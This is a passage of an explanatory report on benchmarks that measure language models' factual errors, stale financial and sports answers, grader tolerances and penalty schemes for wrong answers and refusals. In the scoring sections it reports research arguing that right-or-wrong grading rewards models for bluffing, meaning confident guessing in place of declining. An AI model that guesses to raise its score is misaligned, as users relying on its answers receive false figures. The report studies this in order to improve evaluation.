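In most of these errors, the model accurately reported a real number that answered a slightly different question, rather than inventing one. To identify stale answers, a grader could use the dated files to count the wrong answers that match reference answers from earlier days, though a match might be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues report only whether an answer was right or wrong.

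The definition errors also suggest that some questions may be ambiguous. If two reputable data providers adjust a price differently, a question that asks for "the adjusted price" has more than one defensible answer, but the answer key accepts only one provider's figure. Some of the missing quarter may therefore reflect disagreements between sources, though the paper does not report how many failures were of each type.

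The study has other limits. All 153 questions are in Chinese, and each needs only one value from one request, so none tests whether a model can combine figures. The database serves shares, funds, indices and economic statistics well, but the benchmark leaves out currencies, commodities and derivatives. A company owns the database, so outsiders can check the saved answers but cannot freely run the programs. Any mistakes in the database also end up in the answer key.

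Wang and colleagues suggest that the method would work in any field with a stable source of data. A league's results service could supply the answer to "What was the club's latest result?" each morning. The program's author would have to decide what counts as a result when officials abandon a match, much as *LiveSearch* had to define the latest session for a share that nobody traded. For a question about a club's coach, the daily run would return the same name for months, then a new name on the day the database recorded the change.

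### How close is close enough?

A test of prices needs some tolerance because the grader may fetch the reference price an hour after the model answers, or one source may round to two decimals and another to three. If the tolerance is too narrow, correct answers fail, and if it is too wide, stale answers pass.

*FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by type of asset. It has 635 questions written by financial experts, of which 244 ask for current values such as IBM's latest closing price. Scripts fetch the answers to these 244 after the markets close. For major shares and indices, the grader allows only rounding differences. For smaller regional indices, it accepts any value between the day's low and high. For exchange rates, it accepts the same range plus a margin on both sides, because data providers quote slightly different rates.

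The wider ranges can let a stale answer through. In one example in the grader's instructions, the dollar trades between 7.1855 and 7.1934 yuan, and the previous day's close was 7.1900, so a model that gave that close would pass. In another, the latest gold price is $3,383.20 an ounce and the tolerance is $0.60 either way. The instructions accept an answer of $3,382.70, although the answer says that the price dates from the evening before. The tolerance avoids penalizing a model whose source is slightly behind, but it also accepts the previous day's price if the price has hardly moved since.

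The grader is also instructed to check only the numbers and ignore dates, because time zones and trading calendars make dates hard to compare. A reply with the right price but the wrong date gets full credit, even though it would mislead a user who relied on the date.

*LiveSearch* and *FinSearchComp* both use another language model as the grader. It finds the final answer in each reply and applies the matching rule. This saves a lot of labour, since replies come in many forms and units, but the grader can misread them. Hu, Jiao and colleagues found that the grader agreed with human graders on 95.5% to 99.8% of the questions about historical data, but on only about 91.5% of those about current values. If the grader is wrong about one answer in twelve, a lead of a few points on the time-sensitive questions is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

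Language models also tend to favour answers from their own family, so Wang and colleagues used a grader from Google, which had no model among the six they compared. The grader receives the name of the matching rule but no numerical tolerance, so borderline cases depend partly on its judgement.

The published scores for *FinSearchComp* are from August 2025 and are no longer current. On questions about current values in Western and other global markets, Grok 4 with web search scored 87.3%, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 76.9%. ByteDance's DouBao scored 61.2% on those questions but led on Chinese markets with 88.3%, compared with 64.9% for Grok 4. Human experts with search tools scored 100% on both. Search tools and sources probably explain as much of the difference between the markets as the models do.

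Seven models without search scored zero on the global questions. On the Chinese questions, one of them scored 2.2% and the rest scored zero. These questions therefore test retrieval, whereas the same models could answer some of the historical questions from stored knowledge. A direct connection to financial data helped further. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3% on current values through DeepSeek's website and 69.2% through a Tencent product that added a financial data service, though the two products may have differed in other ways.

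*FinSearchComp* is still in use and appears among the tests in the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), which describes a model from the ByteDance team that built the benchmark. *FinSearchComp* leaves out adjusted share prices because databases disagree about them, while *LiveSearch* includes them and marks answers that use a different adjustment as wrong. Leaving these prices out makes the score easier to interpret, but including them brings the test closer to the problems that analysts face.

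### Questions about periods that have ended

Much financial research concerns the past, so its answers change less. The Finance Agent Benchmark, run by the company Vals AI, tests whether models can do a junior analyst's work with company filings. One question is whether the US health insurer Centene was closer to owing its customers a rebate in 2020 or in 2025. The answer depends on accounts for two completed years, so it won't change unless the company restates them.

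A fixed answer can leak into training data, so Vals AI keeps the test questions private. It also replaces the benchmark from time to time. Claude Opus 4.7 led one version in May 2026 with 64.4%, according to *Finance Agent v1.1*. The same model scored 51.5% on the next version, which had harder questions and stricter numerical tolerances. Gemini 4 Argon was that version's final leader, in October, with 65.4%, according to *Finance Agent v2*.

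In the newest scores, for version 2.1, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* put Claude Fable 5.2 first on 19 November 2026 with 69.5%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. Opus 5.5 had scored 58.6% on version 2, so version 2.1 seems to have been easier for it or graded more leniently. Scores from different versions therefore can't be used to measure how quickly models are improving. With *LiveSearch*, by contrast, a researcher could ask a new model the same questions next year.

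Grading is more complex than in the tests of single prices. In version 2, each question has a list of weighted checks, some of which cover facts or figures that a useful answer must contain. A reply that misses any of these required items gets zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted average of the checks. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the replies. All three companies also have models in the ranking, though using three graders should dilute any favouritism by one.

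The Finance Agent scores are a weak measure of stale answers, because a model may also lose points for using the wrong accounting convention, missing a footnote or making an error in a long calculation. In version 2, the top scores were 84.8% for analysing earnings reports and 34.5% for building financial models. A user who wants yesterday's closing price would learn more from *LiveSearch* or the time-sensitive questions in *FinSearchComp*, though they are easier.

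None of these tests shows that a model found a correct number in a sound way. A model might take the right price from an unreliable page, or give an old price that happens to match the new one. *FinFIRST* (2026), a set of 123 financial search tasks, also examines the evidence behind each answer. Across 15 model configurations, 17.5% of correct answers lacked a complete chain of evidence that someone else could verify.

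## Are finance and sports questions harder than others?

Finance and sports questions were harder than others in 2024, at least on CRAG, a benchmark from Meta that also covers music, film and general questions. In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) report that systems with retrieval scored much lower on finance and sports than on the other subjects. But the answers to the finance questions change much faster than those to the film questions, and more of the sports questions contain a false assumption. The low scores may therefore have little to do with the subjects themselves.

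### What CRAG contains

CRAG has 4,409 questions in English. Software made 1,984 of them by filling templates, such as "what is the first album of [music artist]?", with names from a database. Meta chose popular, less popular and obscure names in about equal numbers. Annotators wrote the other 2,425 questions, based on what people might ask an assistant, and took the answers from the web.

People also labelled each question by how fast its answer changes. The answer to a real-time question, such as Costco's share price today, can change within seconds. Fast-changing answers, such as the time of tonight's Lakers game, change at most daily. Slow-changing answers, such as last year's Grammy winner, change at most yearly, and static answers never change.

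| Subject | Questions | Real-time | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Static | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1,039 | 42% | 20% | 18% | 21% | 8% |
| Sports | 833 | 0% | 33% | 26% | 41% | 19% |
| Music | 624 | under 1% | 6% | 24% | 69% | 11% |
| Film | 1,125 | 0% | 2% | 22% | 76% | 9% |
| General | 788 | under 1% | 4% | 26% | 70% | 15% |

Finance has 434 of CRAG's 437 real-time questions. Sports has none, so CRAG doesn't test live scores, even though they change as unpredictably as share prices.

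To keep the answers from going out of date, Meta saved up to 50 web pages for each question and recorded when it was asked. It also built a database of 2.6 million entities, which a system can query through 38 functions. A system tested on this material in 2026 must still give the answer that was correct in 2024.

A reply counts as right, wrong or missing, where "missing" mostly means the system declined to answer. The percentages below are shares of all questions, including those the system declined. CRAG's overall score is the share right minus the share wrong.

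### The 2024 results

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, on 1,335 of the questions.

| Material supplied | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% |
| Five web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Five web pages and the database | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% |
| 50 web pages and the database | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% |

The fullest retrieval setup raised the share of questions answered correctly by 10 percentage points and the share answered incorrectly by 17. When the model gave an answer, it was right 71% of the time without retrieval and 59% of the time with it. Yang and colleagues attribute the added errors to irrelevant material in the search results.

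Part of the problem was that GPT-4 Turbo received only about 4,000 tokens of web text. For over 30% of the questions, the saved pages contained the answer, but the software cut it off before the model saw it. Current models can take in far more text, so this probably causes fewer errors now.

Commercial assistants did better. Between May and July 2024, Yang and colleagues put the questions to five that searched the live web, and human graders marked the replies. Meta's assistant for smart glasses answered 16.0% of the questions wrongly, Gemini Advanced 16.6%, Copilot Pro 17.9%, ChatGPT Plus 25.0% and Perplexity 25.3%. Real-time and fast-changing questions were still among the hardest, as were those about less popular names.

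CRAG was also the basis of the 2024 KDD Cup contest. *MARAGS* (DeHaven, 2024) describes an entry that used a small Llama 3 model and came second in one task and third in another. The entry did worst on finance questions, and its score was steadily lower for questions whose answers change faster.

### Results since 2024

Newer studies still use CRAG, but the main ones don't compare results across its subjects. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval, before any special training, answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. It is a much smaller model than GPT-4 Turbo but got a higher share right than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024. It also got more wrong, and the retrieval set-up may have been different.

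CRAG's successor, *CRAG-MM*, contains questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 with search answered 62.7% of single questions correctly and 30.5% incorrectly. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 ones, because a system may fail by not recognising the object in the picture. The new benchmark has a category for sports and games, but no finance category and no false-premise type.

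Studies of finance alone give error rates but no comparison with other subjects. *K-FinHallu* (2026) examines a Korean financial chatbot in real use, where assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies as errors. Experts inspected 434 of those and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which gives an estimated rate of about 21.9% of all replies. The flagged errors also included replies based on outdated documents. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) reports accuracy on finance tasks of 0.67 for GPT-5.5 and 0.56 for Claude Opus 4.7, both at low reasoning effort. It doesn't score accuracy on research into companies' performance, partly because the answers change over time, so its accuracy scores leave out much of what makes finance difficult.

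### Speed of change

Differences in how quickly facts change could by themselves produce a large gap between subjects. Suppose a system correctly answers 10% of real-time questions, 20% of fast-changing ones, 40% of slow-changing ones and 50% of static ones, whatever the subject. With CRAG's mix of questions, it would correctly answer 26% of finance questions, 38% of sports questions and 47% of film questions.

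The published results break the scores down by subject, how fast the answers change, popularity and question type, but only one at a time. Meta has released 2,706 of the questions, so a researcher could compare subjects at the same speed of change, such as static finance questions with static film questions, or fast-changing finance questions with fast-changing sports questions. If the gap between subjects disappeared, speed of change would be the likely explanation. This comparison isn't possible for real-time questions, because nearly all of them are about finance.

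One contest entry suggests how fast-changing facts cause errors. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that came second in two of the three tasks. For finance and sports questions, it used only the database, not the web pages, to make sure that the information was recent enough. To query the database, the system had to convert words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates. When Ouyang and colleagues removed that step, the share of correct answers across all subjects fell from 46.8% to 28.5%.

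The share of wrong answers also fell, from 15.5% to 10.0%, because the system declined to answer far more often. In this design, losing the date mostly led to missing answers instead of stale ones. A system that falls back on web pages might well give an old value. Wang and colleagues point out in *LiveSearch* that a correct value in finance is often wrong a day later.

Contest scores are a poor basis for comparing subjects, however. Ouyang and colleagues had no live data for music, film or general questions, so they programmed the system to reply "I don't know" to those whose answers change quickly. That protected its score on those subjects, but it still had to attempt such questions in finance and sports.

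### Obscure names

Obscurity probably explains less of the gap, because Meta included similar numbers of template questions about popular (661), less popular (658) and obscure (665) names. But Meta ranked popularity separately for each type of entity, so an obscure company may still be better known than an obscure musician. The questions that annotators wrote are not balanced this way.

On the template questions, GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval did worse when the names were more obscure. Its score, the share of answers that were right minus the share that were wrong, was 21% for popular names, 11% for less popular ones and 8% for obscure ones. Retrieval lowered the score for popular names by 4 points and raised the other two by 7 and 6 points, so the gap between popular and obscure names shrank from 13 points to 3.

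A later system nearly closed the gap between popular and obscure names. In *KERAG*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) fetched all the potentially relevant database records around a name, where earlier methods looked for one specific fact. They tuned the system on some of CRAG's questions and tested it on others. It was right on 75% of questions about popular names and 71% of those about obscure ones, and it was wrong slightly less often about the obscure ones because it declined to answer more of them. If a database holds both companies' earnings, an obscure company's are therefore not much harder to report than a famous company's. The difference may be larger if the only source is a page that a search engine ranks low.

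### Exact numbers

CRAG doesn't label numeric answers, so its published results can't show whether numbers are harder than names. In finance, it is also hard to tell whether a question is difficult because the answer is a number or because the answer changes often. CRAG's database functions for companies return share prices, dividends, market values and earnings per share, most of which change often.

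DeHaven suggests that finance scores were low partly because of weak arithmetic and partly because much financial data online is in charts that a text-only system can't read. DeHaven also noticed that a common way to find bad training examples, which is to look for those the model still predicts poorly after long training, didn't work well for finance, perhaps because a wrong price resembles the right one. If Apple closed at $203.51, a prediction of $204.52 shares most of its digits with the correct answer, whereas a wrong film title usually shares few words with the right one.

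A model can also get the number wrong when it has the right records. Sun and colleagues' system retrieved the necessary information for 96.7% of the questions but answered only about 76% of those correctly. Some CRAG questions require a calculation, such as the total points the New Orleans Pelicans scored in January 2022. A model has to pick out exactly that month's games and add up the team's scores.

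*Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) tests models on a similar task, turning match commentary into tables of player statistics. The models sometimes counted events that had not happened or missed real ones. When the researchers replaced the names in basketball commentary with anonymous labels, Gemini's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, and some statistics ended up in another player's row. The commentary contained all the information needed, so these errors came from keeping count, and newer data would not have prevented them.

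### False premises

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. CRAG's example asks for the name of Taylor Swift's rap album from before she turned to pop, but she has never released one. CRAG has 525 such questions. They make up 19% of its sports questions, more than twice their share in finance. Because CRAG labels them, a researcher can remove them and compare the subjects again. Comparing subjects on false-premise questions alone is harder, because the test set of 1,335 questions has only about 26 false-premise finance questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 19 points.

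In sports and finance, a question's premise can be false one day and true the next. On 4 July 2026, the question "How many goals did Haaland score against Brazil at this World Cup?" had a false premise, because the match was a day away. By 6 July the answer was two. A model needs to know when the match took place, as well as what happened in it, to reject the question on the first date and answer it on the second.

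Yang and colleagues found that simple retrieval systems did badly on questions with false premises and that commercial assistants did much better. Some of the difference may come from the grading. For these questions, CRAG's automatic grader accepts only the reply "invalid question", while human graders judged whether the commercial assistants' replies were accurate and useful. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a question asking how many times the basketball player Stephen Curry has won the NBA dunk contest. He has never entered it, so "zero" is true, but such an automatic grader would mark it wrong.

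DeHaven's small model scored about as well on questions with false premises as the leading systems in the CRAG paper. Its training examples always kept "invalid question" as the answer to these questions, so the model may have learned when to use that phrase. That is useful in the contest, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the model would handle a user's mistaken question.

A false premise can also be harder to spot. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that most tests use a premise that a model can check in one step, and instead uses questions that need several. For example, a question about the dividend paid by the company that bought Harlow assumes that a takeover went through. Making models more suspicious can also do harm. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of premises makes models worse at answering questions in general.

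### Evidence on sports

Outside CRAG, there is little direct evidence on sports facts. The most extreme result comes from 26 sports questions that Kazei dropped after Qwen3-1.7B got none of them right. The model was right 30% of the time on the four subjects that stayed in the study. A model that could answer one sports question in ten would still get zero out of 26 about once in 15 tries, so Qwen3-1.7B's true accuracy on sports may not be zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 30%. Qwen3-1.7B is tiny by current standards, and the 26 questions, chosen by one person, may have been unusually hard.

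Models do much better on sports questions whose answers don't change. In *Let's Play Across Cultures*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested models on the history, rules and tactics of traditional sports from 11 countries. GPT-4o, already an older model, chose the right option about 87% of the time. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would get 25% right, and recalling a match score without options is harder. Even so, the result suggests that sports questions aren't hard for language models simply because they are about sports.

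Models also make errors when they are given a match report. In *SUMMIR*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models extract statements about cricket, football, basketball and baseball matches from news articles. By one measure, the articles supported 88% to 97% of the statements. On a stricter measure of whether the article implies each statement, the scores were 50% to 72%. GPT-4o checked the statements, including its own, so the higher figures may be inflated. The two measures differ too much to give a firm rate of false statements, and neither tests what a model can recall.

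How Kumar and colleagues gathered their articles is more relevant to questions about recent results. They searched for reports on 800 matches, within three days of each, but only 7,900 of the 32,630 articles they found passed a first check for relevance. Because the same teams often meet several times, the searches also returned reports of their other matches. In a trial on 996 hand-labelled articles, about one in nine that the checking model accepted was irrelevant. An assistant asked for a team's latest result could make the same mistake and give a stale score from an earlier meeting.

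There still seems to be no public test of how well current models know recent sports results and player statistics. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers published up to July 2025 on large models in sports, and listed nine benchmarks of sports understanding. Seven of the nine use video, for tasks such as following a gymnastics routine or a badminton rally.

The sports benchmarks that do use fresh matches mostly ask for forecasts. In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models predicted all 104 matches of a tournament before kick-off. Each prompt included a file on both teams and a bookmaker's handicap, and a model could earn up to 16 points per match for predictions such as the winner. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) also records forecasts before the outcome is known, each with a timestamp.

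When a model makes such a forecast, it has no result to recall or look up yet. The prompt also supplies many of the facts, so a model could do well with little stored knowledge of football. Even a model that could recall every past score might pick the wrong winner. The researchers could turn *WorldCup Arena* into a test of factual accuracy by asking the same models for the 104 scores after the tournament, with and without search.

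## How should right answers, wrong answers and refusals be scored?

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the scores of all 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup and gives one point for each correct score. The model can recall 60 of them, and its guess for each of the other 44 has a 10% chance of being right. If it answers "I don't know" for those 44, it gets 60 points. If it guesses, it gets about 64 points on average and would rank above a model that didn't guess, even though it also gives about 40 false scores.

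A test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else rewards guessing. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests will get models that bluff, as students do in exams.

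### Making a wrong answer cost something

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. A model that answers can then expect

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points. This is above zero when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). To make some chosen confidence *t* the break-even point, set *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

Kalai and colleagues propose this penalty. Suppose a user asks an assistant for Friday's closing price of Harlow, the imaginary company whose shares closed at 205p. The assistant has found that price but is unsure of its date, and it is 60% confident in the answer.

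| Threshold *t* | Penalty *k* | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Decline |

The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A model that is 70% confident should answer if the penalty is 2 and decline if it is 3.

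Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. A small deduction can be enough to cancel the average gain from blind guessing, such as a quarter of a point on a one-point question with five options.

Most earlier hallucination tests that penalized wrong answers did not tell the model the size of the penalty. Whether a model scored better by guessing or by declining to answer depended on that hidden number, so developers could reasonably dispute the result. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. One model could then be the best at every threshold, by answering only when its confidence is high enough. A tester could check whether a model does this by running the same questions with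 several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers.

### How ten benchmarks grade

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice tests), SWE-bench (software repairs that must pass a set of checks) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard academic questions). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. A refusal can earn some points there, but perhaps fewer than a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, and it may sometimes accept a bluff as correct.

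Because of these results, Kalai and colleagues would rather change existing benchmarks than add new ones. They compare hallucination with a habit of opening replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to discourage that habit, because dropping the word hardly lowers a model's scores on other tests. But a model that learns to decline when unsure loses points on nearly every major benchmark, and a good score on one new hallucination test would hardly make up for that loss. They therefore want stated thresholds in the tests on which developers already compete.

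Benchmark makers have adopted the idea only in part. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, began letting models decline to answer questions in the multiple-choice version of HLE in its Decision Index. In that index, a right answer earns more than 50 points out of 100 and a wrong one fewer than 50, and the exact score depends on the model's confidence. The company's general ranking, the Intelligence Index, uses another version of HLE. According to the company's methodology, the prompt for that version asks the model how confident it is, but the reported score still counts only correct answers.

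Tests of longer work have a similar gap. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal tasks, gives no credit for a document with a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. But a model that would fail anyway loses nothing by inventing a source, because handing in no document would also score zero.

### SimpleQA and CRAG

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, separates refusals from errors by grading each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It has 4,326 short questions on subjects such as history, geography and television. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half right.

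A researcher can use these counts to work out the share of attempted questions that a model got right. That measure is easy to inflate, since a model that answers one easy question and declines the other 4,325 scores 100%. SimpleQA therefore also has an F-score, the harmonic mean of this share and accuracy. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *s* is the share attempted,

*F* = 2*c*/(1 + *s*).

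The F-score is low for a model that declines nearly everything, but it still rewards guessing. One more answer raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, or *c*/(1 + *s*). A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. This threshold never exceeds 50%, even for an excellent model.

Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were also wrong, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). This newer benchmark has 1,000 questions selected from the original set, some of them revised, and better instructions for the automatic grader. Models answer the questions without search or other tools. More accurate reference answers make the counts of right and wrong answers more reliable, but users of the benchmark must still decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

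Neither version tests for stale answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA's rules include that a question's answer should not change over time and that someone could have answered it in 2023. The no-search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly accepts only facts that never change or questions that name a date, such as who was US president in 1995. If the correct answer has never changed, a wrong answer cannot be stale. The errors that these tests count are therefore invented answers or, for questions with a date, sometimes the right value for another date.

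CRAG includes questions about share prices and other changing facts. Its score is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Systems that behave very differently can get the same score. A system that gets 20% right and declines the rest scores 20 out of 100, and so does one that gets 60% right and 40% wrong.

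The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also change which system scores higher. In CRAG's 2024 results, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20 without retrieval and 13.5 with the most retrieved material. If the penalty had been below about 0.6 instead of 1, the version with retrieval would have scored higher.

### AA-Omniscience

A newer benchmark reports errors separately as well as in a combined score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions that Artificial Analysis built to test what models know and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Software based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The tested model has no search or other tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving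 a wrong answer.

A second language model grades the replies. Let *C*, *P*, *I* and *A* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined questions. The two main measures are

index = 100 × (*C* − *I*)/(*C* + *P* + *I* + *A*)

hallucination rate = *I*/(*P* + *I* + *A*).

Accuracy is *C* divided by the total. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, works like CRAG's scale but adds a category for partially correct answers, which score zero. For example, a reply of "25" is partially correct if the reference answer is 24.8.

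The 2025 grading instructions are inconsistent about company figures. They count $100.2 million as correct when the reference answer for earnings is $100 million, but count $28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference answer for profit is $28 million. A model could therefore lose credit for giving a more exact figure than the answer key.

### What is the hallucination rate a share of?

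The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. A rate of 70% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it answered 70% wrongly and declined or partially answered the rest. It doesn't mean that 70% of all the model's answers are false.

A bold model might have 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate, while a cautious one might have 45% accuracy and a 5% hallucination rate. This example assumes that neither gives partially correct answers.

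| Measure | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 68% | 45% |
| Declined, as a share of all questions | 9.6% | 52.25% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22.4% | 2.75% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 24.8% | 5.8% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 70% | 5% |
| Index | 45.6 | 42.25 |

Any of the three "wrong" rows could reasonably be called a hallucination rate. The 21.9% in the Korean chatbot study, for instance, was a share of all replies. By AA-Omniscience's definition, the bold model's rate is 14 times the cautious model's, but the bold model gives about eight times as many wrong answers to the same questions. The index scores the bold model slightly higher because it gains 23 points from extra correct answers and loses 20 from extra errors.

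The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. On 1,000 questions, the bold model gets 680 right and 224 wrong, and declines 96. Suppose its developer retrains it and it now gets those 96 right, while its other answers stay the same. The 224 wrong answers are now all of the questions it fails to get right, so its hallucination rate goes from 70% to 100%. The index, which divides by all questions, rises from 45.6 to 55.2.

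The Intelligence Index has the same problem. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, rather than using the Net Score. Before retraining, the bold model would get 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.5 for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 8.3 out of 15. After retraining, it would get 7.76 for accuracy and 0 for avoiding hallucinations, so its total would fall even though it answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. The example is extreme, but whenever a model that makes some errors replaces a refusal with a correct answer, its hallucination rate rises.

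A milder version of this occurred in September 2026, on the original set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose much less as a share of all questions, from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The two models had the same index score because the extra errors cancelled the extra correct answers.

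### The latest standings

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores fell by two points on average (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a small drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings with a Net Score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

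The formulas let us work out some of the missing figures. Fable 5.1's accuracy and Net Score imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, much like the bold model above. Gemini 4 Carbon must have been right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon was wrong on less than 4%, but its accuracy can't have been much above 48%, because its Net Score was no higher than 46. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer might well prefer Argon to Fable 5.1, despite Argon's lower accuracy.

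Of the six subject areas, business is the closest to finance, and none covers sport. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model on business questions, while Claude 4.1 Opus led overall with an index of 4.8. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should look at results for their own field as well as the overall ranking. The current leaderboard also compares models by subject, with colours scaled separately for each one.

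The company's other finance-related tests measure how well models carry out tasks. On τ³-Banking, which simulates customer support at a fintech company, Fable 5.1 scored nine points higher than Fable 5, although the two were level on AA-Omniscience. A model can evidently get better at following a bank's procedures without becoming a more reliable source of facts.

AA-Omniscience also contains few recent facts. Although the original questions came from up-to-date sources, more than 98% of those with a clear date could have been answered before 2025. Version 1.1 added new questions, but models still answer without search. The standings show how models behave when relying on stored knowledge, so they are weak evidence of whether an assistant with search will give yesterday's closing price or an old one.

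Differences in hallucination rates between models bear on the argument that benchmarks cause models to guess. All developers face much the same benchmarks, yet in November 2025 the hallucination rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model with much lower accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon reached 4% while most tests still gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers can evidently make a model more cautious before every benchmark changes, and some do so by using scores like these as rewards in training. Kalai and colleagues' survey shows that the usual grading gives developers a reason not to make models more cautious, but it can't show how much of the guessing this explains.

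### Who should set the penalty?

A penalty of 1 has no special justification. Under the original AA-Omniscience index, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36 in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues mention a penalty of 0.5 as an alternative. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero, while always declining would still score zero.

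The right penalty depends on what the user does with the answer. Let *G* be the benefit of a correct answer compared with a refusal, and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above

*t* = *L*/(*G* + *L*).

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer may lose no more points than a blank, so *L* is zero and the player should always guess. Suppose instead that someone asks an assistant for Harlow's last closing price before buying 10,000 shares in a private deal. The assistant gives Thursday's 212p instead of Friday's 205p, and the buyer pays £700 too much. If a correct answer would only have saved the buyer a minute looking it up, worth perhaps £1, the assistant should answer only if it is at least 99.9% sure.

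The size of the error matters too. A price of 205.1p would have cost this buyer £10, but most benchmarks would score 205.1p the same as 212p. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. The scheme also has only three outcomes, so it gives no separate credit for a useful reply such as "212p on Thursday; I couldn't find Friday's close."

A benchmark can't simply adopt the trader's penalty, because a high penalty magnifies grading errors. Suppose an automatic grader marks one in twelve correct answers as wrong, which is about how often the grader in *FinSearchComp* disagreed with people on current values. A perfect model would then score 92 out of 100 with no penalty, but only 17 with a penalty of 9.

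Kalai and colleagues accept that a benchmark can't reflect the harm a wrong answer would do in every application, because that harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. The company that runs a product is better placed to choose its threshold. A broker knows what a wrong price can cost its customers and could put a threshold of 99% in its assistant's instructions, while a quiz app could use zero.

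Buyers can also apply their own penalty to published results. If there are no partially correct answers, the score out of 100 is

100 × [accuracy − *k* × hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)].

With a penalty of 1, the bold model in the table leads by about three points. The cautious model moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about 1.17, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 54%. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model leads 37 to 1.

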